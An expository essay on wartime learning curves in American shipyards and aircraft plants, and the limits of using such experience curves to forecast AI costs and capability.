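# Wartime Learning Curves and AI Capability Forecasting

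## What a learning curve is and why AI forecasters use it

A learning curve is the fall in labour or cost per unit as one plant or firm makes more of a product. Engineers in the American aircraft industry noticed the pattern in the 1920s, and it became famous during the Second World War, when shipyards and aircraft factories built complicated machines in very large numbers. Each time total output doubles, the labour needed per unit usually falls by roughly the same percentage. For example, labour per aircraft falls by about the same share between the first aircraft and the second as between the five-hundredth and the thousandth.

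Economists later found the same shape in the costs of whole products and industries when they added together every maker's output. They call this an experience curve, or Wright's law. Henderson writes in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the Boston Consulting Group chose the name "experience curve" in 1966 to distinguish the pattern in total cost from the older finding about labour hours. Forecasters have since used such curves for solar panels and other energy technologies, and some now use them for AI. A forecaster who knows the cost of the first unit, how steeply costs fall and how many units factories will make can calculate the cost of every later unit without knowing how the product gets better.

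### Wright's airframes

Theodore P. Wright was director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, an American aircraft maker, when he published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. According to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, an Air Force thesis that reviews the early literature, Wright had been studying the question since 1922. He plotted the cost of airplanes and its components against the number built. The curves dropped steeply and then flattened, and on logarithmic scales they looked like straight lines. He had little data. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of the Boeing factory that built the B-17 bomber, notes that after years of collecting, Wright's counts were still below 150 airplanes in one case and 40 in the other.

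Wright offered several reasons for the decline. Workers became more proficient, and fewer changes interrupted them. Factories spread the time spent setting up machines and fixtures over more airplanes. Better tooling and standard procedures let the firm hire less skilled people. Mishina points out that this list matches, almost item for item, Adam Smith's 1776 explanation of why a pin factory makes so many pins, and Smith was writing about the scale of production, not accumulated practice. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, adds that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, and that only one of his explanations is unambiguously about an organisation learning. The name "learning curve" therefore implies an explanation that Wright's evidence did not establish.

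### The formula

The standard equation is

c = c1 × Z^(−b)

where c is the cost of the latest unit and c1 the cost of the first. Z is experience, meaning cumulative output to date, which serves as a stand-in for whatever producers have learned. The experience exponent b sets the steepness of the curve. If Z doubles, the new cost is c1 × (2Z)^(−b), which is the old cost multiplied by 2^(−b). That multiplier does not depend on Z, which is why every doubling has the same proportional effect. The learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost per doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b). With b at about 0.32 the multiplier is 0.8 and the learning rate is 20%. Engineers often quote the share of cost that remains, so their "80% curve" is a learning rate of 20%.

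If the first unit costs 100 and the learning rate is 20%, the second unit costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. The tenth costs 48, the hundredth 23 and the thousandth 11. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by 20%, but takes twice as many units as the doubling before and saves less money per unit. The first doubling takes one extra unit and lowers the unit cost by 20, while the doubling from the 512th unit to the 1,024th takes 512 extra units and lowers it by less than 3.

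Taking logarithms of both sides gives log c = log c1 − b × log Z. Plotted with log Z on the horizontal axis and log c on the vertical axis, this is a straight line with slope −b. Equal distances on logarithmic axes stand for equal ratios, so every doubling of output is the same step to the right and every 20% fall in c is the same step down. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), which urged managers outside the aircraft industry to use the method, recommends the logarithmic chart because a straight line is easier to draw and to use for prediction.

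The learning rate matters a great deal over a long production run, and the sources disagree on it. *Profit from the Learning Curve* gives 20% per doubling as the common rate for aircraft, where about three-quarters of the direct labour was assembly. It gives about 15% where assembly and machine work are equal, and about 10% where machines do three-quarters of the work, reasoning that people learn and machines mostly do not. Henderson puts the wartime fall in aircraft labour lower, at roughly 10 to 15%. Thompson records that by 1968 the Boston Consulting Group was claiming 20 to 30% for total cost, continuing indefinitely. After ten doublings, a product that started at 100 costs 35 at a learning rate of 10%, 11 at 20% and 3 at 30%.

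The line is also not always straight. According to Colasuonno, Wright's own curve for total cost changed slope at the hundredth, thousandth and ten-thousandth unit. Twenty years later, in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, Asher (1956) was still examining whether a straight line on logarithmic axes describes airframe costs accurately.

### The cost of a unit and the average so far

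"Cost" in the formula can mean the cumulative average, which is the average cost of all units made so far, or the cost of each individual unit. The two readings give quite different budgets. Colasuonno attributes the cumulative average version to Wright, as does GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, guidance from the US government's audit office. In GAO's example, which uses a learning rate of 10%, if the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. J. R. Crawford, who worked from wartime aircraft data, applied the constant percentage to each unit's cost.

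The table works out both rules for a first unit of 100 and a learning rate of 20%.

| Units made | Unit rule: cost of the last unit | Unit rule: total spent | Average rule: cost of the last unit | Average rule: total spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 180 | 60 | 160 |
| 4 | 64 | 314 | 45 | 256 |
| 8 | 51 | 535 | 35 | 410 |

Under the average rule the first two units must average 80, so they cost 160 together and the second costs only 60. The management accountant Martin writes the total under this rule as 100 × X^0.678, where X is the number of units made. A buyer who confuses the two rules will be wrong by about 30% on the total cost of eight units. The mistake affects the level of the curve much more than its steepness, because in a long run both rules give nearly parallel lines on logarithmic axes, with the average about one and a half times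 the cost of the latest unit. An average also responds slowly to a sudden rise in cost, because it includes all the earlier units. In the formula above, c is the cost of a unit, not the average.

### Description, forecast and cause

People draw three kinds of conclusion from a straight line on such a chart. The first is a description of the past, that cost fell by about 20% each time output doubled, which anyone with the records can check. The second is a forecast that the next doubling will bring a further 20% fall. This assumes the line will continue, and forecasters usually test it with a hindcast, fitting the line to early data only and scoring it against later data. The third and strongest is a causal claim that making more units cuts the cost, so a government or firm that orders extra units will get cheaper ones. Supporters of subsidy programmes rely on the causal claim when they talk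 of pushing a technology down its learning curve.

A good fit supports the description and lends some support to the forecast, but it is very little evidence for the causal claim. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, an essay in the innovation research newsletter What's New Under the Sun, shows why with an invented example. The cost of solar panels falls 20% every two years because of laboratory research, experience has no effect, and each 20% cut in price doubles demand. In 1976 the industry makes 0.2 megawatts every two years and has made 0.4 in total. By 1978 the price has dropped 20%, sales have doubled to 0.4 megawatts and the total is 0.8. By 1980 the price has dropped another 20%, sales are 0.8 and the total is 1.6. Cost falls exactly 20% with each doubling of total output, which is a perfect experience curve. Yet a subsidy for panels would not make them any cheaper to produce,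 because only the research lowers their cost.

The same pattern appears whenever cost falls at a steady continuous rate g and experience grows at a steady continuous rate r. The points lie on a straight line on log-log axes, with an apparent exponent b equal to g divided by r. In the example, g is about 0.11 per year and r about 0.35, which gives the familiar 0.32. The line would appear even if experience had no effect on cost.

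Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, identify three difficulties in showing that experience lowers costs. First, falling prices can raise output, so the causation may run the other way. Second, other factors also improve productivity, such as knowledge from other industries. Third, adding a time trend to the statistical model, to account for cost declines that happen over time regardless of a producer's output, usually fails to solve the problem. Output in most industries grows exponentially, so the logarithm of experience rises almost in step with the date, and the model cannot separate their effects.

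Mishina raises a related problem about scale. A factory's monthly output usually grows along with its cumulative output, so it is rarely possible to tell from the data whether costs fell because the workforce had built many aircraft or because it was now building many at once. The difference matters because gains from scale could disappear when the production rate drops, while gains from practice might last.

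### Forecasting by experience and by date

The main alternative to Wright's law is to forecast cost from time alone. Economists often call this Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubled at regular intervals. The general form of the law is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, so the forecaster needs no production figures.

While output grows steadily, it hardly matters whether costs are forecast by experience or by date. What's New Under the Sun shows forecasts of solar-panel costs out to 2024 by both methods, and they are nearly identical. The forecasts diverge when production leaves its trend. Suppose a product costs 100 today, and every two years its experience has doubled and its cost has fallen 20%. If that trend continues, both methods put the cost at 80 two years from now. If a war or a subsidy makes experience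 quadruple in those two years, the forecast by experience drops to 64 and the forecast by date stays at 80. If the factories close, the forecast by experience stays at 100 and the forecast by date is still 80.

Separating the two therefore requires evidence from periods when output jumped or collapsed for reasons unrelated to cost. This is why Lafond and colleagues studied the war, when battlefield needs drove orders up and then down again. The same difficulty applies to AI, where spending, output and performance have all risen quickly together.

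### The quantities that AI forecasters use

We can count the airframes a factory produces, but in AI several quantities could stand in for cost or experience, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The cost of a training run is the money a developer spends to train a model once, mostly on chips and electricity. Some estimates also include staff salaries. Compute can grow faster than cost because the price of an operation falls as chips improve. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress.

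Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations, and a year later better methods achieve the same performance with a quarter as many. Algorithmic progress is fourfold. If the developer then uses these methods to train a new model with 10^26 operations, training compute has risen tenfold and effective compute fortyfold. The cost of the training run has also risen tenfold if the price per operation is unchanged, and by less if the price has fallen.

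Price at fixed capability is the cost of using the cheapest finished model that can reach a given score on a benchmark, or standard test. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, tracked this price on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In one case, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science was about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and in less than 18 months it fell to about 0.04 cents. Across the benchmarks, the price fell about 13-fold a year.

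This is the price customers pay, so it includes any seller's margin; Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when a level of performance is new. Estimates of the rate also depend heavily on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that put the yearly fall at about 3-fold on one set of competition mathematics problems, 24-fold on another, and anywhere from 10-fold to 1,000-fold across performance levels. All these figures are rates per year and don't measure experience, so calculating a learning rate from them requires first deciding what counts as experience for AI developers and how fast they accumulate it.

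Forecasters apply wartime records and experience curves to robots, AI costs and AI capability. Robots are easy to count as units, although *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses the wartime growth of output, not the wartime cost curve. For AI costs, forecasters ask whether the price of a given level of performance falls with use and investment or simply with time. For capability, they ask whether performance rises predictably with some measure of experience, such as the total compute developers have used so far.

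## What the wartime aircraft and ship records first showed

Studying a learning curve properly requires a product that stays the same while factories make it in large numbers, and a count of the labour that went into each unit. Peacetime industry rarely supplies both, but the American war effort did, on a very large scale. *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson, 1944) put employment in aircraft manufacture at no more than 100,000 in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1945) reported that shipyard employment rose from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1,723,000 in December 1943. Much of that growth came in places with little shipbuilding before the war. Yards on the Gulf of Mexico, for example, grew from 7,200 workers to 238,800 in four years.

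Economists have continued to study these records. Rapping, who analysed the shipyards in 1965, pointed out that the yards had a new product, mass-production methods, workers who had never built ships, and managers who had done well in other industries but knew nothing of this one. If experience matters anywhere, it should matter for people with so much to learn, though for the same reason the learning rates they achieved are probably a poor guide to a mature industry. Mishina adds that Boeing's B-17 programme was too short for general technical progress to affect it much, and that the factory made almost nothing else. The records were also unusually good. Billon's 1960 doctoral thesis, *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting*, reviews the early studies and describes how the Army Air Forces made production reports compulsory because labour, factory space and materials were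 all scarce.

### The Liberty ship programme

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel, 441 feet long, that could carry about 10,800 tons. The US Maritime Commission, which ordered merchant ships for the government, authorised more than 300 of them in June 1941, and 16 yards eventually built 2,699. The design included only essential equipment and used standard structural parts that workers could assemble before moving them to the slipway. The design stayed nearly fixed, so a yard's two-hundredth ship was much the same as its first.

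Rapping's index of labour hours per ship fell from 100 in December 1941 to 45 in December 1944, so output per hour rose by 122%. He calls this about 40% a year, which is the total gain divided by three, but the compound rate is about 30% a year. Both rates are far above the 2.4% a year he gives for the whole American economy from 1909 to 1961.

Building time for Liberty ships fell from more than six months for the earliest ships to about 30 days by late 1943. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in the nine yards that had delivered at least 100 of them by October 1944, the first ship at each yard took 237 days on average from keel laying to delivery, and ships 41 to 50 took 59 days. The four largest yards averaged 32 days per ship for ships 191 to 200.

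The Bureau published labour hours for each yard but did not name the yards. The table gives its figures for the four largest, in thousands of hours per ship. The last column gives a learning rate calculated by comparing the hours for ships 41–50 with those for ships 291–300. Between those two groups, a yard's experience grew about 6.5 times, or 2.7 doublings.

| Yard | Ships 1–10 | Ships 41–50 | Ships 91–100 | Ships 191–200 | Ships 291–300 | Learning rate |
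| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,024 | 673 | 616 | 515 | 485 | 11% |
| B | 1,009 | 590 | 544 | 301 | 275 | 25% |
| C | 899 | 661 | 437 | 348 | 327 | 23% |
| D | 1,241 | 820 | 515 | 421 | 448 | 20% |

Four yards built the same ship to the same plans, and all started at roughly a million hours per ship, but their learning rates ranged from 11% to 25%. The declines were less smooth than a fitted line suggests. Yard B's hours fell by 39% between ships 91–100 and ships 131–140, whereas a steady 25% decline per doubling would have cut them by about 14%. Yard D reached its low of 413,000 hours at ships 181–190, then drifted up to 456,000 for its last six ships.

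Averages across yards can mislead because yards dropped out as the count rose. The Bureau reports that ships 291–300 took 29.3% of the hours of the first ten, but the average for the first ten covers all 16 yards, including several slow ones that soon switched to other vessels, while the average for ships 291–300 covers only the four in the table. Those four averaged about 1,043,000 hours on their own first ten ships, so their hours fell to 37% of the starting level.

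### Searle's comparison of yards and ship types

Allan Searle, at the same Bureau, made the first broad study of these data. *Productivity changes in selected wartime shipbuilding programs* (Searle, 1945) covered Liberty ships, the faster Victory ships that followed them, tankers and standard cargo ships. Searle drew on the Maritime Commission, the Navy and the yards' own reports, and counted all labour, including supervisors, clerks and maintenance staff. He plotted hours per ship against each yard's cumulative output on logarithmic paper and found that hours fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled.

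Learning rates for individual programmes ranged from 10% to 26%. According to Billon, the variation was mostly between yards, and the average rates for the four kinds of ship were almost identical. A forecaster therefore cannot use an average rate for cargo ships, for example, to predict a new yard's learning rate.

Lafond and colleagues read Searle's finding as support for the idea that management quality has a large effect on cost. The Bureau's bulletin gives more physical reasons. It ranks experience among the most important influences on labour hours but says that it would not have been decisive alone. The yards with the lowest hours stood on waste land with room to put the fabricating shops right beside the slipways. Some had cranes that could lift 80 tons, where 20 was more usual, so they could finish whole deck houses on the ground before laying the keel. The best yards also welded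 their ships throughout, while others combined welding with riveting, which required punching, drilling and reaming thousands of holes. A good manager might have chosen all of these things, so the two explanations overlap, and Searle's data cannot separate their effects.

### Airframes and the 80% curve

Aircraft factories built many different models, so analysts usually measured labour per pound of airframe. In August 1945 Kenneth Middleton, also at the Bureau, plotted hours per pound against the total pounds each plant had produced. According to Billon, Middleton concluded that the customary estimate of a 20% fall in labour per pound with each doubling of output was too cautious, and that about 30% was more representative. He credited the gains mainly to larger total output and to mass-production methods that used specialised workers, machines and hand tools.

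Two years later J. R. Crawford and a colleague named Strauss, working for the Air Force, averaged the hours per pound of 118 wartime models at each point in their production runs and fitted a line to the averages. Hours per pound fell by 20.3% each time cumulative output doubled. The rate was 21% for fighters and 23% for bombers and transports. Billon thinks this study did more than any other to make the "80% curve" the industry's standard.

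The plateau in the overall average after about 3,000 aircraft comes from the changing mix of models, though it is easy to misread as the end of learning. Only fighters had runs past 10,000, and they took more labour per pound than bombers and transports, so the average levelled off as the other types dropped out. Labour per pound for fighters alone kept falling. Crawford and Strauss also listed 15 circumstances that could make a model differ from the average, including design changes, parts shortages and military priority, and judged that these mattered more than the type of aircraft or the newness of the plant.

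### Alchian's test of the curves as forecasts

None of this shows how far a planner can trust the curve for the next aircraft. Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, set out to measure that. In *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production* (1963), he recalls looking for cost estimates for alternative weapon systems in 1948. Because of the production data, he avoided the embarrassing mistake of relating cost to the rate of output and leaving out the number of aircraft already built. He finished the paper by 1949, but it relied on classified data and was not published openly until 1963.

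His test compared the labour that a fitted curve predicted for the first thousand aircraft of a model with the labour the manufacturer actually used. Colasuonno reports that an average curve for the whole industry missed by a weighted average of 25%, as did a curve for the aircraft's class, such as bombers or fighters. A curve fitted to the manufacturer's own past performance missed by 22%. Knowing who would build the aircraft therefore helped little, which suggests that a firm's learning rate did not carry over reliably from one model to the next.

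For a planner who budgeted 10 million hours, an error of 25% is 2.5 million hours, or more than a thousand people working for a year. That is a serious mistake when labour is short, and some forecasts were worse, since 25% is an average. Ignoring the curve would still have caused a far larger error. At a learning rate of 20%, a thousand aircraft take about as much labour as 159 copies of the first one, so a planner who multiplied the first aircraft's hours by a thousand would overestimate the labour about sixfold. Planners could use the curve to estimate roughly how many factories a programme needed, but it was much too imprecise for fixing a contract price or a hiring schedule.

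A small mistake in the learning rate can cause an error of this size. A planner who assumes 20% when the true rate is 22% overestimates the labour for the first thousand aircraft by about 22%. Learning rates at Searle's yards differed by much more than two percentage points.

Billon's own test suggests that waiting for early production data is a partial remedy. He studied 54 products from three Midwestern manufacturers that did not use learning curves in planning, partly to check whether the pattern exists only because firms set their schedules by it. Hours still fell regularly in most cases. Because learning rates varied too much between products for past models to be a good guide, he estimated each product's rate from its first few production lots and used that to forecast the rest. His forecasts were within 7% of the actual hours for 72% of the products and within 13% for 90%, although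 about one in fourteen missed by 20 to 25%. The curve is therefore useful once production is under way, but governments usually have to choose between weapons before then, when it is of limited use. However, Johnstone's *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (2022) cites work from 2008 in which a close fit to past lots did not ensure an accurate forecast of later ones, even for a nearly identical product from a single factory.

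### Asher and the bend in the line

Alchian also looked for the point at which labour hours stop falling, but found no sign of it in his data. He left open what might happen at much larger outputs. Asher, working at RAND a few years later, took a different approach to the same question and asked whether the curve for a whole aircraft could be straight.

His argument is that an aircraft's total labour is the sum of the labour in several departments, so if each department's curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes and the slopes differ, the curve for the total cannot be straight. Take an invented aircraft whose first unit needs 80 hours of assembly, falling 25% per doubling, and 20 hours of machining, falling 10%. The second unit takes 60 + 18 = 78 hours, a reduction of 22%. After ten doublings, assembly needs 4.5 hours and machining 7.0. Machining now makes up most of the total, and the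 last doubling cut the total by only 16.5%. Extending the original 22% rate would have given a forecast of 8.3 hours, when the true figure is 11.5.

According to Colasuonno, Asher judged the line for his fighter data to be straight for roughly the first 300 aircraft and found that extending it from the hundredth to the thousandth could produce an error of more than 25%. Projecting from the 600th to the thousandth produced little error. The line for total cost also bent, because materials get cheaper more slowly than labour does, and materials rose from about 10% of production cost for the first aircraft to almost 40% for the thousandth.

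Asher argued that many wartime curves looked straight because the industry was switching from small batches to mass production throughout the war, and each round of new methods lowered the limit that the curve would otherwise have approached. That may also be why Alchian found no limit. If Asher was right, the wartime curves stayed straight for so long partly because of a change of methods that an industry goes through only once.

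### Rapping's production function

The studies discussed so far compared labour with cumulative output and left out equipment. Rapping tried to include it by using a production function, an equation that estimates a yard's yearly deliveries from its labour and capital. He added a term for experience, so that a yard that had already built more ships could deliver more with the same workforce and plant. His estimates of the rise in yearly deliveries for each doubling of experience averaged 17%.

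That figure measures extra output while Searle's measures saved labour, so the two are not directly comparable. If a yard delivers 17% more ships from the same inputs, each ship takes 1/1.17 of the inputs it took before, a saving of about 15%. This is somewhat below Searle's typical 20%, as one would expect if better equipment or larger-scale production caused part of the raw fall in hours. Rapping concluded that learning by workers and organisations was a major cause of the wartime gains.

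His method is a real improvement, but it can only account for what he measured. Cumulative output never falls, and in these yards it rose while managers installed cranes, rearranged shops, replaced rivets with welds and gave each worker a narrower job. If a yard received its heavy cranes around its hundredth ship, its hours per ship would fall from then on even if no one had learned anything, and a regression with poor data on cranes would attribute the fall to experience. Other changes could lower the recorded hours without lowering the true cost. Colasuonno notes that subcontractors usually did not report their hours to the main aircraft manufacturers, who estimated them, so errors in those estimates would distort the curve.

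Economists studied ships and aircraft, the programmes that grew fastest, but the shipyards' steep learning curves did not make wartime industry as a whole more efficient. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, an article in the *Economic History Review*, finds that total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year across American manufacturing between 1941 and 1944. It is also unsettled how much of the shipyards' own gain came from experience. Thompson, with fuller figures on their equipment, later credited much of it to machinery.

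## Machinery, quality and capacity as rival explanations

Rapping had no figures for the machinery in each shipyard, so he counted its ways, the berths on which a yard builds and launches hulls. That count hardly changed after a yard opened, even if its managers added cranes, workshops and welding machines.

Thompson later found much better records in the Maritime Commission and Coast Guard files at the US National Archives. Thompson (1997), a draft titled *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, studied Calship in Los Angeles, one of the largest yards. In the 2001 article of the same title, Thompson rebuilt the capital records of six yards. Nearly two-thirds of their final capital stock arrived after shipbuilding was well under way. Economists call this increase in plant and equipment per worker capital deepening.

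### What the capital records did to the estimate

Thompson used a production function of the same general kind as Rapping's:

Q = A × K^α × L^β × Z^γ

Here Q is a yard's monthly output, K its capital, L its labour and Z its experience, and A is a constant. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output depends on capital, labour and experience respectively. Doubling experience while capital and labour stay the same multiplies output by 2^γ.

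Without the new capital figures, doubling experience appeared to raise monthly output by 41%. With them, the gain fell to 22%, while doubling capital raised output by 67%. The exponent on experience, γ, drops from about 0.50 to 0.29, so a little more than half of the original learning effect remains.

A yard that goes from its 8th ship to its 256th doubles its cumulative output five times. At 41% per doubling, experience alone would raise output 5.6-fold with the same workforce and plant. At 22%, it would raise output 2.7-fold. If the yard's capital also triples, as it would if two-thirds of the final stock arrived late, the extra capital multiplies output by another 2.3, for a combined gain of about sixfold. Both versions of the equation describe roughly the same total growth, but the one with the 22% rate attributes part of it to capital.

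The remaining effect is still large. A 22% gain in output from the same inputs means each ship needs about 18% less of every input. The 22% gain is also larger than the 17% that Rapping estimated from yearly data, so the fair comparison is between Thompson's own two figures, which come from the same yards.

Thompson's 1997 draft made a much stronger claim, that capital, lower quality, changes in production methods and fuller use of the yard explained virtually all the gains at Calship and left almost nothing for learning. His estimates for six yards do not support that. The draft is still useful as a warning about the earliest ships, because a learning curve that starts at the first ship partly measures the completion of the yard. Calship laid its first keel in May 1941, only four months after work began on the yard. That ship took 1.73 million hours of labour, and the yard's last Liberty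 ship took 475,000. Thompson suggested that perhaps half of the wartime growth in productivity reflected how inefficiently the yards had built their first dozen or so ships, often before they had the equipment for mass production.

Differences between yards also fit the capital explanation, though not perfectly. The four yards with above-average productivity had about 41 tons of crane capacity per way, compared with 27 tons at the three less productive yards. The more productive yards also had about 60% more prefabrication space. But Bethlehem-Fairfield, one of the less productive yards, had the most expensive machinery per way of all seven.

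Thompson cautioned that capital and experience moved together, which makes it hard to say exactly how much each contributed. In the draft he called cumulative output an excellent proxy for the capital stock. That explains why Rapping's equation fitted so well without good capital data. It also makes Thompson's own estimate sensitive to errors in the capital records, since a modest error could shift a good deal of the estimated contribution between capital and experience.

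### Whether the machinery came from experience

Defenders of the learning explanation can fairly reply that managers do not know on the first day which cranes a yard will need. They find out by building ships and seeing where work piles up, then ask for equipment to clear the bottleneck. On this view, part of the crane's contribution comes from experience, and an equation that counts the crane separately understates learning. The same could be true of research if a laboratory works on problems discovered in the factory.

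Thompson's answer relies on when the investments were made. On 3 January 1941 the US government announced that it would supply 200 ships to Britain, and a week later the Maritime Commission approved Calship's first six ways. Congress funded another 200 ships in late March, and the Commission approved eight more ways in April. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships on 16 January 1942. On the same day the Commission approved $2.8 million for more prefabrication buildings and for electrical and automatic welding equipment. Calship had laid 19 keels by then but had not delivered any ships. Thompson concluded that the major investments were immediate responses to unexpected growth in the government's shipbuilding programme, which is hard to dispute for the January 1942 investment.

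Thompson's case is weaker for later purchases. In June 1942 the Commission approved $1.9 million for larger cranes and more welding equipment at Calship, which had already laid 50 keels. Its managers could easily have learned by then that crane capacity was holding them back. Thompson himself quotes Vice Admiral Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, who told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". Vickery also toured the yards and told managers what others were doing better, so a yard's new equipment might reflect another yard's experience.

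The dates are good evidence about why the money arrived when it did, but much weaker evidence about how managers chose what to buy. If some of those choices reflected what managers had learned from building ships, Thompson's 22% underestimates everything experience contributed. The 41% is probably too high, because orders clearly drove much of the investment. For a forecaster, the lower figure is the better guide to what a yard gains by building more ships with the equipment it already has, and the higher one applies only if investment grows alongside output as quickly as it did in 1942.

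### Ships that cracked

Hours per ship measure efficiency only if the ships are equally good. More than 10% of the Liberty ships developed fractures, some of them disastrous. Thompson blamed poor supervision and defective welding, which he linked to incentive payments for fast work. Each ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welders supplied about a third of the direct labour, so hurrying the welders was an effective way to lower the recorded hours.

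The Coast Guard's records allowed Thompson to check this ship by ship. In the draft he found that productivity was an excellent predictor of whether a ship would later fracture. However, the effect on the learning curve was small. In the 2001 article he estimated that the decline in quality accounted for about 5% of measured productivity growth.

Quality is a minor correction for Liberty ships, but it could be a larger one for other products. Analysts could measure the ships' defects only because the failures were dramatic and a government agency kept a list of them. A factory that saves labour by causing defects that appear years later, or that customers never report, would have an equally impressive learning curve. Users would bear the cost, which would not appear in the factory's accounts.

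### Boeing after the machines had arrived

The record of Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle is hard to reconcile with the view that machinery explains most of the wartime gains. Mishina calculated that Boeing had installed 69% of its wartime plant and equipment by the end of 1941 and 96% by the end of 1942. Direct labour per airframe nevertheless kept falling, from 142,837 hours for each of the first five production aircraft, delivered in September 1941, to 15,316 hours in August 1944. Boeing had planned the plant for 75 aircraft a month and delivered 362 in March 1944.

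Mishina considered several other explanations. Boeing had never built aircraft in quantity, so it had little earlier experience. Its engineers made about 1,550 design changes to the production models, but most responded to combat problems and added armament, which if anything made the aircraft harder to assemble. He also found no sign that quality fell, since the Army inspected each bomber rigorously. The workforce became less skilled, because experienced men enlisted or became supervisors and Boeing hired whoever was available. Boeing employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944. When the plant performed best, most of its workers had worked in a factory for only a year or two.

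He attributed the gains to the production system, meaning the way managers organised the flow of work. The number of aircraft under construction at any time equals monthly output multiplied by the number of months each one spends in the plant. A plant therefore holds 150 aircraft whether it builds 100 a month and each takes a month and a half, or builds 300 a month and each takes half a month. Boeing was short of floor space, so it could raise output only by moving aircraft through faster. The average time in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.

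Managers divided the work into more, smaller subassemblies, so more people could work on the same aircraft without getting in each other's way. Better templates and procedures made parts fit the first time, which mattered because assembly took about 80% of direct labour and much of that was rework. Parts also had to arrive just when a section needed them, since there was no room to store them. According to Mishina, most of the time saved had been spent waiting, moving things and correcting mistakes.

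Part of this saving came from moving labour into a category that the curve leaves out. The staff who planned and controlled production grew from 200 in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945. Some of them worked on the newer B-29 bomber, but none of their time appears in the direct hours, so total labour per aircraft must have fallen less steeply than the curve shows.

Mishina then tested whether elapsed time, cumulative output or the highest monthly output the plant had yet reached best explained the hours. All three measures of experience rise together while a factory is expanding, but after March 1944 Boeing cut production. Hours rose to 21,357 per airframe by December, although cumulative output was still growing and the standard curve therefore predicts that they should have kept falling. The highest rate yet reached stayed constant, and an equation using that measure, the current rate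 of output and capital per worker fitted both the expansion and the cutback. Each doubling of the highest rate went with a fall of about 30% in hours. Once Mishina included the highest rate, cumulative output had no detectable effect.

He called this "learning by stretching". The plant learned when it had to do something new, and learned little from repeating the same work at the same rate. This is a kind of experience, so he did not reject learning from experience, only the usual way of counting it. Under Wright's curve, a factory that builds 100 aircraft a month for two years keeps improving, but under Mishina's model it stops improving after it first reaches 100 a month.

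His result rests on one plant and on nine months of declining production, when Boeing was also converting the plant to work on the B-29. The conversion alone could have raised hours per B-17, and Mishina acknowledges that the confusion may have hidden some learning. In a comment published with Mishina's study, Ross Thomson, a different economist from the one who studied the shipyards, argued that managers who learn to run a plant better can both raise its output and lower its hours. A new production record might then be a result of learning, and Mishina's equation would wrongly treat it as the cause.

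Thomson also pointed out that Boeing's productivity grew about 14% a month until mid-1942 and about 4% a month afterwards. At those rates it roughly tripled in the first nine months and nearly tripled again over the next two years. Boeing was still introducing new tools and mass-production methods in the first period, so its early gains may have had much the same source as Calship's. Mishina's explanation is most convincing for the second period, when there was little new equipment.

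Equipment alone could also produce disappointing results. Ford built a much more heavily mechanised bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan, with permanent steel dies and moving conveyors, to show aircraft makers how the car industry worked. The plant was very efficient once it was running, but it took so long to start up that the war ended before it reached peak capacity.

### Aircraft plants that were short of capacity

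Mishina could not tell whether other factories also learned by stretching. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) studied the question across the American aircraft industry, using monthly reports that manufacturers sent to the Army Air Forces. The data cover 61 plants and 204 production lines, where a line means one model built in one plant.

Ilzetzki began with a problem that affects all the older studies. The government gave orders to the plants it expected to deliver. He found that the lines with the most cumulative output in May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier. A researcher fitting a standard learning curve would conclude that experience raised productivity, although the higher productivity may have come first and attracted the orders.

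To avoid this, Ilzetzki needed changes in demand unrelated to how well a particular plant was doing. He divided aircraft into six types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. For each production line, he used the monthly output of all the other lines making the same type to predict its demand. When commanders decided that bombers needed fighter escorts, for example, demand rose at fighter plants in general, regardless of each plant's recent record. Economists call a predictor like this an instrumental variable. It works if strategy, not expected gains in manufacturing, determined the mix of types, and he quotes wartime planning documents that support this.

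He found that a 1% increase in demand raised aircraft per hour worked by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity rose by a similar amount. After the same increase in demand, plants that were already running their machines for more of the week at the start of the war gained about 60% more in output per hour than the others and about twice as much in total factor productivity.

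He argues that a busy plant has more to gain from better methods. A plant with idle machines can meet a new order by hiring more people for the day shift. When a plant is already running nights and weekends, each extra aircraft becomes increasingly expensive to build, so reorganising the work becomes worthwhile. He presents evidence that the busy plants sent more work to outside suppliers and controlled absenteeism better, and more tentative evidence that they were more likely to adopt production-line methods when demand rose. Ordinary cost-cutting was probably a weaker motive, because most contracts repaid the manufacturer's audited costs and added a fixed fee.

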